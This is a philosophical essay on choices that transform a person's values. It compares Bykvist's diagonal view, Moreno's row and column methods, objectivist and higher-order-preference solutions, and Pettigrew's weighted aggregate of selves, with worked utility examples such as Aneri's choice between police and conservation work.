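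We need to know why the person will be glad. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) distinguish preferences that change because someone learns about the world from those that change fundamentally, without new information about something the person already wanted. Suppose that after two years in the police Aneri prefers the work to conservation. She may have discovered that officers on patrol decide for themselves how to handle most of what they meet. The job then offers more of something she valued all along, and she would have been glad to know this before choosing. Alternatively, the job may be as restrictive as she expected, and she may have stopped minding. She could have predicted that she would stop minding, but that would not have answered her objection.

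Aneri can look for the difference in advance by asking former officers who still care about self-direction how much of it the job allows. She can also ask whether people grow content with almost any job they stay in. If they do, the contentment of serving officers is little evidence about police work in particular. Howard's paper gives the example of an old man from the Fratellini family of clowns who blessed his father on television for breaking his legs when he was a child, so that he would walk comically. He might well have been just as grateful if his father had left him unharmed. Howard concludes that anyone who relies on another person's future attitudes must consider the attitudes that person would have in every relevant future. The same point applies to nudges that cause people to approve of them.

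Sometimes the same process both teaches a person something and changes what she values. Cheragh's higher standards may let her see faults that were always in her prose. Her later opinion of the book would then be better informed than her present one, and she should take it seriously as a judgement of the book. But she could form that opinion only by writing the novel. If better literary judgement is worth having, she may have been right to write the novel, even though she will reasonably wish she hadn't.

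## Each possible life judged by the attitudes of the person living it

When Pettigrew compares the bleak book with the frothy one, he scores each by the values that reading it would produce. Krister Bykvist had already built a theory of prudence on the same kind of comparison. He holds that a life is good for someone if they favour it while living it. On his view, one life is better for them than another if they would favour the first while living it more than they would favour the second while living that one. What they would think of either life while living the other doesn't count.

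### The marriage dilemma

In 2006, Bykvist used the dilemma of the unmarried person who will prefer being single if they marry, and being married if they don't, to develop the theory. These preferences don't show how the person would feel about either life, so the table adds illustrative numbers. A positive number means the person favours a life, a negative number means they dislike it, and zero means they are indifferent.

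| | Single life | Married life |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes if single | +5 | +8 |
| Attitudes if married | −3 | −5 |

If they stay single, they will like their life and think marriage would have been even better. If they marry, they will dislike their life and think being single would also have been bad, but less so.

Bykvist rejects actualism, the theory that the preferences a person actually ends up with settle which life is better. On this theory, the single life is better if this person marries and married life is better if they stay single, so they choose wrongly either way. In *Jagträd och välfärd* (2018), a later paper in Swedish, Bykvist observes that there is a right act in each case, but the person can never perform it because it would stop being right if they did. Actualism also can't guide someone who is still deciding, since they would have to know what they will do before working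 out what they should do.

An actualist could respond by judging every possible life by the preferences the person actually has, so that the verdict no longer shifts with the choice. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* gives two reasons against this. First, it means judging a person's other possible lives by preferences they might not have in those lives, however much those lives would have changed their character. Second, it gives us no way to compare the lives that were open to a child who was never conceived, since that child has no actual preferences.

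Bykvist also rejects the survival of the strongest preference. In the table, the person prefers marriage by 3 points if single and prefers being single by 2 points if married, so on this theory they should marry. They would then live a life they disliked when they could have had one they liked.

Parfit had suggested something similar in an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* about what makes a life go best. He imagines choosing between a party and an evening at home reading *King Lear*, when he would regret neither choice. If only the preferences he ends up with matter, each evening is better than the other. Parfit concludes that we must also consider the preferences he would have had if he had chosen differently. If he would be only mildly glad to have gone to the party but extremely glad to have stayed at home, then staying at home is better. That seems right, but in his example we assume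 that he also enjoys the evening he is so glad to have chosen. The marriage dilemma separates how strongly a person prefers one life to another from how much they like the life they have.

A preference only ranks two things, and a person can rank one life above another while liking both or disliking both. Bykvist therefore distinguishes preferring something from *favouring* it, which means having a positive attitude towards it. Roughly, someone who favours a life feels drawn to it, enjoys thinking about it and sees it as good. In his example, most people prefer not having a headache to having one but feel neutral about not having one. If satisfying the preference were itself a benefit, people could improve their lives by acquiring preferences for not having headaches and then satisfying them.

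His other main claim is that attitudes from one possible life don't affect how good a different life is. He supports it with an abstract example, which we can fill in with careers. Suppose someone would be indifferent to accountancy (a score of 0) and give baking 20, whichever of the two they took up. Baking is clearly the better life. Now suppose they could also become a monk, and that as a monk they would give accountancy 50 and baking 5. If we add up the attitudes of all three possible selves, accountancy comes out ahead by 50 to 45. But the monk is no better informed or more rational than the others, and if the person doesn't enter the monastery, they will never hold the monk's opinions.

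The marriage dilemma is easy to resolve if we exclude attitudes from other lives. The person would rate single life +5 if they were single and married life −5 if they were married, so single life is better for them. We can call this approach the *diagonal view* because the relevant numbers lie on the table's diagonal from top left to bottom right.

In this case we don't need to measure attitudes precisely, because one self likes their life and the other dislikes theirs. Aneri's choice is harder. She would favour whichever career she was pursuing, so the result depends on whether one self's 7 is really more than the other's 6. Baumann (2018), in *What Will Be Best for Me?*, argues that the options in such decisions are not comparable in the way the choice requires.

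### When every possible self agrees

The diagonal view conflicts with a principle that Bykvist calls *Dominance*, which seems hard to deny. Under this principle, if a person would prefer life A to life B whichever of them they were living, then A should be better for them. Bykvist gives an example in which the principle leads to a contradiction.

| | Life A | Life B |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes if living A | 0 | −2 |
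| Attitudes if living B | 8 | 6 |

The person would prefer A to B in either life, so Dominance implies that A is better. But they would be indifferent to A while living it and would favour B while living it. If favouring one's own life is what makes it good, B is good for them and A is not, so A can't be the better life.

Bykvist gives up Dominance, partly because it can rank lives in a circle. Suppose a person could live life A, B or C. In life A, they would rank C first, A second and B third. In life B, they would rank A first, B second and C third. In life C, they would rank B first, C second and A third. Each ranking is consistent. But the person would prefer A to B in both of those lives, B to C in both of those, and C to A in both of those. Dominance then implies that each life is better than one of the others and worse than the remaining one, so the person has no best option.

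He also considers a case in which the person would rate both lives −20 if they lived A and +20 if they lived B. They would be indifferent between the two either way. If we consult only comparative preferences, we have to say the lives are equally good, although the person would detest living A and love living B.

A defender of Dominance might hope that better-informed selves would not disagree in these ways. Perhaps someone thinking of marriage would stop wanting it if they knew they would dislike it. This is plausible for people who want to be married only if they will still favour marriage once married. Bykvist, who credits Parfit with discussing such conditional desires, replies that ideals are different. A person who wants to be honest usually wants this even for a future in which they have become dishonest and stopped caring about honesty. Full information would not make such a person's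 possible selves agree, because what fully informed people want still depends on their character, and different lives produce different characters.

We could also avoid the contradiction by judging the lives only relative to one set of attitudes or the other. Neither life is good relative to the attitudes the person would have in A, and both are good relative to those they would have in B, while A is the better life relative to either set. Bykvist objects that we wanted to know whether a life is good or better for the person, not just relative to some of their attitudes. He returned to the problem in *Can Unstable Preferences Provide a Stable Standard of Well-Being?* (2010), where he argues that attitudes can provide a stable standard if each self judges only its own life.

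His examples against Dominance are persuasive largely because the person would be indifferent or miserable in one life and would like the other. The diagonal view is harder to accept when every attitude is positive. Suppose someone living A would give A 5 and B 4, while someone living B would give A 20 and B 10. Both prefer A, but on the diagonal view B is twice as good, and the reason may be only that living B makes a person enthusiastic about everything. A defender can reply that an enthusiastic life really is a better one to live. That may be true, but it means that on the diagonal view a life can rank much higher because of a change in the person that has little to do with the merits of the life.

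### Regret about the life not led

The single person in the marriage dilemma may go through life regretting that they never married. On the diagonal view, this matters only if it makes their attitude to the life they have less favorable. In comments on Bykvist's 2006 paper, the philosopher Dennis McKerlie suggested that comparative preferences should affect welfare more directly. He describes someone who is satisfied with their career but deeply regrets never managing to write a book that properly expressed their best ideas. The regret seems to make their life worse, even though they like the life they have.

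Bykvist agrees that regret can make a life worse but sees no need to count it separately. The attitudes in his theory are towards a life as a whole, so we should ask how the person feels about having this career together with this regret. Their answer will already include any harm the regret does. If they rate that whole life 5, subtracting more because they would have rated another life 10 would count the regret twice.

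Subtracting a penalty for regret also has strange results. Suppose the penalty is the gap between the rating a person gives their own life and the rating they give the life they rank highest. Someone rates their own life 0 and an alternative 20, so their total is −20. If they lived the alternative, they would still rate it 20, but they would rate a third life of perfect bliss 100. The penalty would then be 80 and their total −60. The life they would love scores worse than the one they feel indifferent to because they can imagine a better one, possibly one that nobody could bring about.

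McKerlie also suggests that it may be bad for a person to have a frustrated preference, whether or not they feel regret. Bykvist replies by imagining someone who is living the life they rank first out of many. They prefer the second life to the third and the third to the fourth, but none of these preferences is satisfied, because none of those lives is happening. It would be absurd to say that this makes their life worse. One could instead count only the absence of lives a person ranks above their own, but Bykvist says that "the absence of a good does not make a bad" and asks how this absence could harm the person if it causes no unwanted feelings.

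Bykvist seems right about penalties, but his reply relies heavily on the overall attitude. In McKerlie's example, the person's satisfaction with their career might come from rarely thinking about the book. Bykvist assumes that the attitudes in his model are rational and autonomous, and in his later work that they are also informed. Real people's opinions of their own lives often don't meet these conditions, so asking them how satisfied they are will not always reveal the attitude that matters on his theory.

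### Periods within one life

Unlike the unmarried person, who can live only one of the two lives, Fernando will live through both his working years and his retirement, with different values in each. Bykvist (2022), in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, applies the diagonal view to such changes. He uses an *attitudinal matrix*, a table with a row for each self who holds an attitude and a column for each period the attitude is about. On this view, how well off someone was in their youth depends only on the attitude they had then towards that part of their life.

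Moreno (2025) disputes this in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?* with the example of someone who lives adventurously when young and quietly when old, and prefers each way of living while living it.

| | Adventurous youth | Quiet old age | Sum of row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young self | 10 | −5 | 5 |
| Old self | −3 | 7 | 4 |
| Sum of column | 7 | 2 | 9 |

On the diagonal view, the person's youth has a value of 10 and their old age a value of 7. If we add along the rows, we get 5 for youth and 4 for old age, because we credit each period with all the attitudes the person holds during it. If we add down the columns, we get 7 and 2, because we credit each period with all the attitudes the person ever holds towards it. Youth scores higher on every method here, but the methods can rank the periods differently in other cases.

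Bykvist's main argument for the diagonal is that nothing can be good for a person at a time unless it engages them at that time. A period that someone is completely indifferent to while living through it is not good for them then, however warmly they looked forward to it or will look back on it. The diagonal view also works when one self cannot grasp the life of another. A child may be too young to imagine adult life, and the adult too old to remember childhood. Two cells of the matrix are then empty, but we can still compare how the child felt about childhood with how the adult feels about adulthood.

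Bykvist offers a counterexample to each of the other methods. In the case against adding rows, the young self gives youth −2 and old age +2, and the old self gives them −4 and +4. Each row adds up to zero, so by this method the person is no better off in old age than in youth. In the case against adding columns, the young self gives youth −2 and old age −4, and the old self gives them +2 and +4, so each column adds up to zero. But in both cases the person disliked their life when they were young and likes it now that they are old, so he concludes that their life has improved.

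Bykvist thinks that the attitudes people have towards other parts of their lives can matter too. Suppose an author finishes their greatest work and then falls into a coma, and the manuscript is published as they had hoped. Bykvist thinks that this makes their life as a whole better, although it makes no period of it better. He says the same of an unhappy child who longs for a fulfilling future and later gets it. He compares such benefits to the shape of a story, which belongs to the whole and not to any one chapter, and he leaves open how much they count.

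### Better off and better for

Moreno thinks that the dispute confuses two questions. Suppose someone owns a watch and a ring throughout their life. When they are young, they love the watch and dislike the ring, and when they are old, they love the ring and dislike the watch. We can put these attitudes in a table with a row for each period of life and a column for each object. To find how well off the person is in youth, given how they feel then about both objects, we add along a row. To find how good the ring is for them over their whole life, we add down a column. Both questions are sensible, but they are easy to confuse when the things being judged are periods of life, because a period is both a time when a person has attitudes and something they have attitudes about.

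On this account, Bykvist's counterexamples lose some of their force, because in both cases we can say that there has been some improvement. When the rows add up to zero, the person is equally well off in youth and old age, but the columns give −6 and +6, so old age is a better period *for* them. When the columns add up to zero, the periods are equally good for them, but the rows give −6 and +6, so they are better *off* in old age.

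For any matrix with two periods, the improvement from the first period to the second as measured by the rows, plus the improvement as measured by the columns, equals twice the improvement along the diagonal. So whenever the diagonal shows that a life got better, at least one of Moreno's measures will too. In the table about youth and old age, the rows fall by 1 and the columns by 5, for a total of 6, which is twice the diagonal's fall from 10 to 7.

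Moreno also has an explanation of why the diagonal view seems so plausible. A young person who loves grapes may know that they will dislike them in old age. If we ask how they feel about having grapes when they are old, they may say they would like it, but they are probably imagining eating grapes now. They don't care what their older self eats. When people are indifferent in this way to other periods of their lives, each self is happy to let the others run their own lives, and only the diagonal matters. But some people do care now about what happens later. Moreno thinks it is arbitrary to ignore that attitude when we ask how well off they are now, just because it is about the future.

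Her argument applies to Fernando, who actually wants part of his pension to go to charity. It is less clear that what happens to his pension affects how well off he is while he is still working. Moreno imagines a young person in a bad period saying that the knowledge and hope of something better made life worth living. But hope is a feeling they have at the time and would have even if the better future never came. Suppose two children are equally unhappy and equally hopeful, and only one later gets the life they hoped for. If we add along the rows, that child was already better off during childhood. Bykvist's view, that the child's life went better as a whole but their childhood did not, seems more accurate.

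The disagreement may make little practical difference. Moreno's two methods always give the same total for a whole life, which in her example is 9. Bykvist would start with 10 and 7 and then make some allowance for the −5 and the −3. If he counted those attitudes at full weight, he would also arrive at 9. Moreno thinks it still matters which question we ask about a single period. A friend who wants to visit when they can give the most comfort needs to know when the person will be worst off, which the rows show. But if we are asking whether an extra period would make a life better, we should look at the columns, because we need to know how all the person's selves would regard that period.

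Her objection doesn't apply to the marriage dilemma. If the person marries, the single life never happens, so no later period of it can satisfy or frustrate their attitude towards it. The diagonal view is therefore easier to defend for comparing separate lives than for comparing parts of one life.

### Becoming easier to please

Aneri would rate police work 7 if she were a police officer and conservation work 6 if she were a conservation officer, so on the diagonal view she should join the police. The same result follows if she always values getting whatever she endorses at the time, a proposal that Pettigrew calls the Unchanging Utility Solution and rejects. He objects that it makes a change of values too easy to justify, and this objection also applies to Bykvist's view.

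To see the problem, suppose Cheragh has written her novel and thinks it falls short. She could spend two years revising it to meet her standards, or take a pill that lowers them until she admires the draft. If she would be equally pleased with her life either way, the two options are equally good on the diagonal view, and if the revision would be exhausting, the pill is better. Yet most of us would think Cheragh has a reason to improve the book that isn't also a reason to lower her standards. The philosopher Dale Dorsey discusses the general question of whether we have as much reason to fit our desires to the world as to fit the world to our desires.

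Looking at attitudes to whole lives answers part of this worry. In his appendix, Parfit imagines being given a drug so addictive that he wakes every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, which he can always satisfy. If we added up his satisfied desires, his life would be going very well. But he would probably still prefer not to be an addict, and on Bykvist's theory this attitude to his life as a whole is what counts. Cheragh's case is harder because her pill could also change her attitude to her whole life.

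Bykvist could reply that his model includes only autonomous attitudes, and that admiration produced by a pill isn't autonomous. But he would then need a test that excludes the pill's effect without excluding the slow effect of a police career on Aneri, because excluding her new values would remove the 7 for police work. Aneri would not have reasoned her way to those values either, so the test would have to identify something wrong with the pill other than its speed.

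A more promising reply is that attitudes are only part of what makes a life good. Bykvist is sympathetic to theories on which achievement, knowledge or other valuable things matter too. He uses this idea in his Swedish paper to answer an objection about Helen Keller, the American author and activist who was deaf and blind. Suppose she would have rated her actual life 15, and a life without her disabilities 20 if she had lived it. It seems to follow that she should wish she had been born without them. Bykvist denies this, because people can reasonably care about their moral, political and artistic achievements as well as their welfare. And if such achievements are part of welfare, her actual life may have been better for her.

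The same reasoning would give Cheragh a reason to revise her novel, since a good book is a greater achievement than a bad one she happens to admire. It is less help in Aneri's case, because nothing in her story suggests that conservation is a finer achievement than policing. Bykvist could instead distinguish what is better for a person from what they have reason to choose. But this would be a large concession, because he assumes in the Swedish paper that prudence requires people to maximize their own welfare. The 2007 paper ends by acknowledging that the theory doesn't yet deal with the creation of new desires.

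Aneri's case also raises a specific difficulty, because Bykvist assumes for simplicity that a person has the same attitudes throughout each possible life. That is true of Aneri if she chooses conservation, but if she joins the police, her life will include the period before her values changed, when she wanted a different career. On Bykvist's later account, a person's attitudes towards other periods of their life affect how well that life goes as a whole, so Aneri's present attitudes should count for something after all. To estimate how much difference this makes, we can take the score she would give each career while doing it and add a fraction of her present score for that career. Conservation gets 6 plus that fraction of 6, and police work gets 7 plus the same fraction of 3. Police work is then the better choice only if her present attitudes count for less than a third as much as her later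 ones.

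## A standard above both selves, or no standard at all

The answers so far all rely on what one or another of Aneri's selves values. We could instead look for a standard with authority over both selves, such as Aneri's own opinion about which values to have, or the truth about which values are correct. If there is no such standard, there may be no fact about which career it is rational for her to prefer.

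### The person one wants to be

Pettigrew's character Giang values seriousness in everything, from the films he watches to his conversations. When his friends joke among themselves, he knows he could join in and enjoy it, but he thinks it would be a waste of time. He would like to value seriousness slightly less and frivolity slightly more, as his friend Gail does, and he is sure that his preferences would drift towards hers if they spent more time together.

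Giang has a *higher-order preference*, which is a preference about what preferences to have. One proposal is that such preferences should settle choices that change a person's values, so Giang should see more of Gail. Pettigrew calls this the Utility of Utility Solution and attributes something close to it to Ullmann-Margalit. In a more elaborate version, a person scores each option by every set of values they might have, and gives more weight to the values they would most like to have. Suppose Aneri wants to keep caring about self-direction, so she gives her present values a weight of 0.7 and the values she would have as a police officer a weight of 0.3. Conservation then scores (0.7 × 6) + (0.3 × 2) = 4.8, and police work scores (0.7 × 3) + (0.3 × 7) = 4.2.

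But higher-order preferences can change along with the others. In *Big Decisions*, Ullmann-Margalit suggests that second-order preferences are crucial to understanding the man who feared that children would make him boring, but she adds that his changed too. Beforehand, he did not want to have the preferences of the father he would become, and afterwards he seems to have approved of having them. We could look for a third-order preference to decide between the two. Pettigrew imagines wishing he preferred Handel to *The X Factor* while hating himself for the snobbery of that wish. Few people have preferences above this level, and those could change as well.

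Pettigrew also sees no reason why higher-order preferences should outrank the others. Suppose someone believes that the temperature is below 15°C but denies that it is below 30°C. They have to give up one of these opinions, but it could be either. Similarly, a man who enjoys spy novels and wishes he preferred Virginia Woolf could learn to love Woolf, or he could drop the wish. Reflecting on one's preferences may expose a fault in them, such as circularity. For cases where there is no such fault, Pettigrew asks whether we should use the old values or the new ones to judge if reflection has improved the preferences.

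Pettigrew still accepts the proposal's verdict about Giang, I think because Giang believes Gail has struck the right balance. If he only envied her popularity, his wish to be like her would carry much less authority. A higher-order preference is most convincing when it expresses a judgement about what is worth valuing, and then the judgement, rather than the preference, needs defending.

Cureton (2016) proposes a different standard, that a prudent person acts in ways she can justify to herself over time. He considers someone who has suddenly become disabled and sees no purpose in going on, although she would soon adopt values that would give her life meaning again. He thinks it would often be irrational for such a person to let herself die. This is persuasive when a person's present values have collapsed and offer little to weigh against her later ones, but Aneri's have not collapsed. She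 could justify conservation to the applicant and police work to the officer, but each would reject the justification that satisfies the other unless some further standard shows which is better.

### Changing one's mind about what is valuable

New parents often say that holding their baby taught them the importance of family. The view Pettigrew calls the One True Utility Solution takes such remarks literally. It holds that there is one correct measure of how valuable each outcome is, and that what people value at a given time reflects their beliefs about that measure, so a change in their values is a change in those beliefs. Pettigrew says that the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood defends something like this view. A person's utility for an outcome is then the average of the values it might really have, weighted by the person's credence in each.

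Parfit also rejects desires as the standard in his later work *Rationality and Reasons*, where he argues that they never provide reasons. The facts that make something worth achieving give us reasons both to want it and to pursue it. Desires still matter indirectly, because fulfilling them may bring pleasure and frustrating them may cause distress. On this view, neither Aneri's 3 for police work nor the officer's 7 is a reason in itself. Each may be evidence about the job's merits, and the officer's enjoyment of it would be one of those merits. Whether Aneri's choice is rational would still depend on what she believes, as it does for the person with the poisoned wine.

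Replacing a conflict between values with a conflict between beliefs about value may be progress, because we don't usually worry about which self's beliefs to use. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella relies on their present credence that it will rain. One explanation is the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's *Reflection Principle*, the principle about belief on which Harman's Reflection for Desires is based. In its general form, it requires a person's present credence to equal the average of the credences they might have later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. If I am sure that tomorrow I will be either 60 or 70 per cent confident of rain on Saturday, and I think these equally likely, I should be 65 per cent confident now.

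Pettigrew proves that the same holds for a person's evaluations of their options, provided that their credences about value obey the principle and that they treat the question of what is valuable as independent of how the world will turn out. For any option *a*,

V(*a*) = p₁V₁(*a*) + p₂V₂(*a*) + … + pₙVₙ(*a*)

Here V(*a*) is the value they now give option *a*, V₁(*a*) to Vₙ(*a*) are the values their possible later selves would give it, and p₁ to pₙ are their present credences that they will become each of those selves, given that they choose *a*.

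His example is Effie, who is 20 and could join the army. She has no strong feelings about it now, but she has seen how people's values develop in their twenties, and she expects that by 30 she will either greatly admire a military career or think very little of it. She thinks these are equally likely, and enlisting would not affect which happens. She also has equal credence in two hypotheses about the true value of a soldier's life. It is worth 9 on one and 1 on the other, and a civilian life is worth 5 on both. By 30, she will be 90 per cent confident in one of the two hypotheses.

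| | Enlisting | Not enlisting |
|---|---|---|
| Effie at 20 | (0.5 × 9) + (0.5 × 1) = 5 | 5 |
| Effie at 30, if she admires soldiering | (0.9 × 9) + (0.1 × 1) = 8.2 | 5 |
| Effie at 30, if she disapproves of it | (0.1 × 9) + (0.9 × 1) = 1.8 | 5 |
| Average of the two later selves | 5 | 5 |

Effie doesn't have to choose between her present values and her later ones, because her present evaluation of each option equals the average of her later evaluations. Pettigrew's online draft gives the later selves' values for not enlisting as 1.8 and 8.2, but the utilities it states make both 5, and the average is 5 either way.

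If she could put off the decision until she is 30 without losing anything, she should wait rather than toss a coin now. She would then enlist if she had come to value soldiering at 8.2, and otherwise remain a civilian, which she values at 5. These outcomes are equally likely, so waiting has an expected value of 6.6, compared with 5 for deciding today. If her values will change because she learns something, she has a reason to learn it before she decides.

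Pettigrew uses a group decision to show why the problem is easier for beliefs than for values. If I choose on behalf of a group whose members share the same values, I can ask for everyone's beliefs, revise my own in response, and act on the result. Nobody can complain of unfairness, because we are all trying to find the truth. If the members have different values and I act on mine, they can complain, even if I have listened carefully to theirs. An objectivist thinks a person's selves are like the first group, since they all want to know what is really valuable. Someone who denies that values aim at truth thinks the selves are like the second group.

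### When later opinions deserve no deference

The Reflection Principle fails when a person expects their opinions to get worse. Pettigrew imagines having just eaten magic mushrooms and knowing that in ten minutes he will be confident that he is floating in outer space. He should not become confident of this now. He therefore considers a weaker principle, which applies only if the later credences will be rational and reached by a rational process.

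Pettigrew applies this to Fernando, who now thinks it better to give his money to charity but will later think it better to give it to his children. On the natural reading, Pettigrew says, Fernando learns nothing in between, and his beliefs about value shift irrationally. He should therefore ignore the later beliefs and commit the money to charity. But this conclusion depends on calling the shift irrational, and a parent who comes to put his children first need not have made a mistake.

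Even the weaker principle fails when reasonable people can disagree. Fernando's partner Franklin plans to give to health charities but knows he will come to prefer educational ones, and he regards both preferences as reasonable. Pettigrew compares him to someone whose evidence supports any credence between 0.44 and 0.47 that the stock market will crash. This person might drift from 0.45 to 0.46 in a couple of hours without learning anything. Even if they know this will happen, they need not move to 0.46 straight away.

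How much to defer to a later opinion depends on how reliable it is. Pettigrew borrows an example from Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec, in which ten people with the same evidence judge a series of hypotheses. Each time, nine are right and one is wrong, and the one who is wrong varies unpredictably. If you judge that a hypothesis is true, you should therefore be 90 per cent confident of it. You then ask one of the others at random. If they disagree with you, one of you is the odd one out, and it is equally likely to be either, so your confidence should fall to 50 per cent. If they agree, you must both be in the majority, so your confidence should rise to 100 per cent. Franklin should treat his later opinion as this kind of evidence and act on his updated beliefs, whether that means sticking to health charities, switching to education or ending up somewhere in between.

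A police career is probably a poor way for Aneri to find out how valuable conformity is, since she might have come to admire independence just as sincerely in a job that rewarded it.

### How much would have to be objective

Pettigrew accepts that there are some objective facts about value. Most people agree, he says, that the destruction of the world is worse than a scratch on his finger. But he objects that the One True Utility Solution requires too many such facts. There would have to be a correct answer to whether self-direction is better than conformity, whether a life spent in nature is better than one spent among books, and whether health matters more than education. Expected utility calculations need numbers, so there would also have to be a correct answer to how much better one is than the other. He finds this "extremely implausible".

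Pettigrew's objection is strong against a single true utility function, but an objectivist does not have to be so precise. He allows that a more liberal version is possible if we stop representing a person's values by one utility function. Parfit's claim that reasons come from what is worth achieving doesn't require exact numbers either. One could hold that cruelty is worse than kindness, and that the merits of conservation and police work are too different for either to be better overall. A person would then have an objective reason not to let a brutal workplace corrupt them, but Aneri's choice would stay open, because nothing in her story suggests that either set of values is mistaken.

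### Choosing without a ranking

Ullmann-Margalit has doubts about rational choice in the biggest decisions because of the kind of change they involve. Decision theory can handle small changes in what a person believes and wants, because we can calculate the new set of beliefs and desires from the old set and the few judgements that changed. But opting, as she describes it, changes how a person organises experience and notices evidence. She compares it to a gestalt switch, in which someone suddenly sees the same picture as something else. The person knows that such a change is coming but, with only the old rationality base to reason from, can't tell what the world will look like afterwards.

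She concludes that we cannot call any such choice rational in the sense of optimal, though it may still be reasonable. She recommends breaking the decision into small, reversible steps where possible. A couple could live together before marrying. An academic with an offer abroad could teach there for a term, then spend a year there with their family, before accepting a permanent post.

This is sensible advice for someone who lacks information, but it is less helpful when the trial changes the person. After a year of police training, Aneri would know more about the job, but she might also have begun to think like an officer. She could reverse each step, but she would be less and less inclined to do so. Ullmann-Margalit's argument also relies on the person being unable to foresee their new outlook. Aneri can foresee hers fairly well and still doesn't know which outlook to use, so the argument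 does not show that her choice lacks a rational answer.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* discusses Rebecca Chan's different reason for thinking that ordinary prudence can't settle such choices. Pascal argued that the chance of infinite happiness makes it worth trying to believe in God. Chan replies that faith would turn the non-believer into someone else in the sense that matters for self-interest, though she accepts that the same person survives in another sense. The believer's happiness would therefore be no benefit to the person now deciding. Her argument is strongest when a conversion would replace nearly everything a person cares about. If Aneri became a police officer and came to value conformity more, she would still have most of her current attachments, and she has ordinary reasons to care how her life as an officer would go.

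Paul thinks people cannot know beforehand what a transformative experience will be worth to them, so she doubts that there are good reasons for choosing one. Her claim depends on common assumptions about rational choice, some of which are part of standard decision theory (Oxford University Press blog, 2021). She proposes that prospective parents ask whether they want to discover what parenthood is like and who they would become, instead of trying to estimate how satisfying it would be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul also wants such choices to be authentic, meaning that people must assign the values themselves instead of taking them from other people's reports.

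But wanting to discover a new life is a present preference, so Paul's proposal still leaves the decision to the present self. The proposal also needs a limit, because a prison sentence would reveal a great deal too. Anyone who refuses prison because it would be awful is relying on an estimate of what the experience would be worth. And a general wish for discovery does not favour either option when both lead to an unfamiliar life, as they do for Ullmann-Margalit's young person who could become a pianist or a physicist.

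### Commitment and aspiration

Ruth Chang is more interested in how making a choice can transform a person than in how a later experience can. She thinks two careers can be *on a par*, meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal, since a slightly higher salary in one would not settle the choice. When a person's reasons don't favor either career, the person can commit to one. Chang thinks this commitment creates a new reason to pursue that career, and that by committing, people partly make themselves into someone for whom it is the right choice.

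Commitment can't have this power in every choice, or people could justify any bad decision by committing to it firmly enough. Chang therefore needs the options to be on a par beforehand. But conservation wins by 6 to 3 on Aneri's present values, and police work wins by 7 to 2 on the officer's, so the careers are not on a par for either self. The disagreement between the two selves might put the careers on a par for Aneri as a whole, but this would have to follow from an account of how the values of different selves combine, which commitment doesn't supply.

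In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard questions whether people acquire new values by making a single decision. A student in a music appreciation class may not enjoy symphonies yet, but she works at listening because she suspects they contain something she can't yet hear. Callard calls the student's reasons *proleptic*, meaning that they depend partly on what she can already appreciate and partly on a value that she grasps only dimly and expects to understand better later. The student treats her present taste as incomplete and judges her progress by the taste she is working towards.

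Callard's account describes something that Parfit leaves out when he says that anyone who foresees a particular improvement in their views has in effect already made it. The music student expects to improve, but she can't see exactly how until she has done the listening. The account also fits Giang better than a ranking of utilities does, because he already sees something worthwhile in Gail's lightness and wants to learn to see more of it.

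The main difficulty is that a dim sense of value can be wrong. A recruit to a cult may also feel that she is beginning to understand something important and judge her progress by the outlook she is working towards. To distinguish her from the music student, we have to say that music really is worth appreciating and the cult's teaching is not, which brings back a modest form of objectivism. Aneri is also not an aspirant, because she does not suspect that conformity has merits she doesn't yet appreciate. She expects to value it more only as a side effect of the job.

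## Pettigrew's weighted sum of past, present and future values

Neither Aneri's higher-order preferences nor an objective ranking of values is sure to settle the dispute between the applicant and the officer. Pettigrew's own answer is to give every self a share in the decision. He treats a person as a kind of group, made up of their past, present and possible future selves, and asks how one member should choose for them all. In his blog post, he says the current self received the power to decide for the group from an earlier self and will pass it on to the next. He thinks the current self must take later selves' values into account, though it may give its own a bit more weight.

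He calls this the Aggregate Utility Solution. It treats a problem about one person's life as one from social choice theory, which studies how to combine several people's opinions into a single opinion.

### The rule

To apply the rule, Aneri lists the outcomes that each option might have. An outcome has to specify how her values would develop, so joining the police and coming to value conformity more is one outcome, and joining without changing is another. For each outcome, she takes the local utility that each of her selves in that outcome gives it, multiplies it by that self's weight, and adds up the results. The total is her decision utility for the outcome. She then calculates each option's expected utility in the ordinary way, from these decision utilities and her present credences. In symbols:

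V(a) = Σ_z Cr(z|a) Σ_t α_t u_t(a,z)

Here V(a) is the value of option a, and Cr(z|a) is her present credence in outcome z, supposing she chooses a. The number u_t(a,z) is the local utility that her self at time t gives to choosing a and getting outcome z, and α_t is that self's weight. The weights are never negative and sum to 1.

The self at a given time can have different values in different outcomes. In five years, for example, Aneri might be an officer or a conservationist. Pettigrew lets the weights vary between outcomes too, so Aneri could give her future self less weight in outcomes where that self has changed more. When a choice involves no change of values, such as whether to take an umbrella, every self assigns the same utility to a given outcome. The weights then make no difference, and the rule agrees with ordinary expected utility theory.

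### How much weight would make Aneri join the police

In Aneri's case, we can set her past selves aside for now and give her present self a weight of α and her later self a weight of 1 − α. If she takes the conservation job, her values stay the same and both selves rate the job 6. Its value is 6α + 6(1 − α), which is 6 whatever the weights. If she joins the police, her present self rates that outcome 3 and her later self, as an officer, rates it 7. Its value is 3α + 7(1 − α), or 7 − 4α. This is more than 6 only if α is below 1/4, so Aneri should join the police only if her later self gets more than three quarters of the weight.

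Pettigrew's draft of the book uses different numbers. Aneri gives conservation 5 and police work 3, and as an officer she would give police work 10. She should then join as long as her present self's weight is below 5/7. The threshold is so much higher because the officer's 10 is twice the 5 for conservation, which is hard to reconcile with Pettigrew's description of police work as only slightly the better fit. In general, the threshold is the officer's score for police work minus the score for conservation, divided by the difference between the two selves' scores for police work. If the officer would rate police work 6.1, the present self could block the change with a weight of about 3 per cent.

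When Aneri is unsure whether her values will change, her present self needs less weight to tip the decision against joining the police. Suppose, as before, that she has a credence of 0.8 that police work will alter her values. If it does, joining is worth 7 − 4α, and if it doesn't, both selves rate it 3. The expected value of joining is 0.8 × (7 − 4α) + 0.2 × 3, or 6.2 − 3.2α, which is higher than the value of conservation only if α is below 1/16.

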